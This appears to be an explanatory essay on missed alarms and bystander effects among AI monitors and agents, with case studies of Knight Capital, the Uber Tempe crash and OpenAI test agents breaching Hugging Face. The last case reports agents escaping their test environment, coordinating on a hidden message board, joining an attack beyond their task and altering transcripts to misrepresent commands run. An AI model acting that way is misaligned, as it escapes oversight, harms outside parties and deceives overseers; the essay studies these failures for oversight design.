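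A group can still be just as likely to act as a single listener. If five listeners each had an independent 31% chance of going for help, at least one would go in 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of cases. Ten monitors could therefore each speak up less often than a single monitor would and still catch as many frauds. But monitors that run on the same model may all miss the same thing, so their chances may not be independent.

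Experiments with language models have tested related behaviour, but they don't answer this question for alarms. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) repeated the seizure experiment with simulated people. Willingness to take responsibility fell as the group grew in one agent design but not in another. The models may have recognised the experiment, which is famous. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that some classic psychological effects appeared in language models only when the prompt named the experiment. It left bystander tests with several agents for future work.

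Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested three models in 22,500 runs with up to five simulated peers that endorsed a false answer. With two peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the false answer. Despite the title, the study measures whether a model goes along with peers who are wrong, whereas in the classic bystander problem the others say nothing.

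*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) varied team size from two to ten and measured how often agents asked each other for information. In a team of ten, one model's agents still asked 96% of the time and were each 96% accurate, but all ten succeeded in only 69% of runs. Ten independent agents with that accuracy would all succeed about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), so the team's failures do not show that its members had become less willing to ask. Other models did change as the team grew. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy per agent, for example, fell from 89% to 15%.

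The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied show a different disadvantage of larger groups. They counted the debates in which an agent in the minority began with the right answer, and whether the group ended with it:

| Agents | Group ended right | Group ended wrong | Share ending right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7.9% of debates | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

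These agents did object, but they were less likely to prevail in larger groups. Adding more monitors to the refund network might therefore make little difference if an objection needs majority support.

Agents can also make people less likely to respond. In interviews for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a worker whose team had an AI agent in its group chat said that colleagues no longer answered requests for help because they saw a reply and assumed somebody was dealing with the problem. This is one person's account, but it describes a risk for any network where an agent acknowledges alarms meant for people.

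As a simple, direct test, the company could show monitor 4 the same forged receipt 50 times when it was the only monitor and 50 times with a note that nine others also had the case, then compare how often it objected.

### Knight Capital's 97 e-mails

Official investigations have examined missed alarms in older automated systems. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the events in an October 2013 order that settled its case against Knight.

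A technician had copied new code to seven of eight servers and missed the last one. On that server, the new orders activated an obsolete function called Power Peg. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on the e-mails by the time the market opened at 9:30.

Knight's staff received the messages, but nobody treated them as a warning. Copies of the e-mails and the code on the servers can establish that much, but explaining why people ignored the messages requires evidence of the company's practices and policies. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the new code.

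It is therefore hard to say that any recipient committed an omission under Knight's own rules. The SEC applied an outside standard, a rule requiring firms with market access to have adequate risk controls, and found that Knight had broken it.

The case also shows the risk of assuming that an alarm would have prevented the harm. When staff tried to stop the orders, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. An earlier alarm would have given them more time, but they might still have made the same mistake.

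### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final report in November 2019.

The vehicle's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path correctly. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It was designed to then wait one second before responding, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause needless emergency manoeuvres. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it.

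The vehicle's log established this sequence, but a log without a braking command looks much the same whether the software crashed or was designed to wait. Investigators had to know the design to tell that the delay was deliberate. They also learned that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The operator was supposed to be the other safeguard. In an interview, she said she had been watching the system's display and not using her phones. But a camera in the vehicle had recorded her repeatedly looking down, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her phone.

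The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed its recordings of operators. Neither decision could have appeared in the log from that night, because Uber had made both long before the drive.

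### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running in internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards off, so this was not a failure of a product in ordinary use. It is still unusually well documented. In its technical report, OpenAI describes several occasions when people at the company saw signs of trouble:

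| Date | What people saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to a test in which agents were using a software store, Artifactory, as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage. Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | They took the affected system offline and added restrictions. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
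| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity | It investigated, and informed Hugging Face the next day |

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, after the first two alerts.

The first alarm reached people, who decided the test could continue. The second led to action against the break-in, but agents set up a new message board on 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. Machine logs can show that an alert was raised and that the test kept running, but only people or their messages to one another could show what the on-call staff advised and what the leaders understood. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

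For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task and joining anyway, so these agents did not fail to notice the problem.

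These records had weaknesses that an ordinary log might not. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations of this kind. There was also so much to read that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### How often do investigators ask why nobody stopped it?

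No study described here counts the questions that investigators ask, so we have no evidence that "why did nobody stop it?" is the most common. The three inquiries suggest that it often comes up as part of another question. The SEC had to decide whether Knight had the controls the law required, and the NTSB had to find a probable cause. Wijk and colleagues asked what the agents did, how they worked together and why they joined the attack, but OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. All three cases appear here because an alarm failed, so they can't show how often alarms fail.

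The closest available counts are of failures rather than why-not questions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of problems between people and agents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people. In another 42, somebody recognised a problem, but an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed. Public incidents are a skewed sample. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that databases record harms only once they become public, and that companies have reputational reasons not to report failures. A near miss that an agent caught in time may never appear in them.

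*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 22 incidents and recommends that every incident report state whether the agent had a way to stop or escalate and whether it did so. Reports should also distinguish agents that did not try to stop from those that tried and could not. The review found one case of the second kind.
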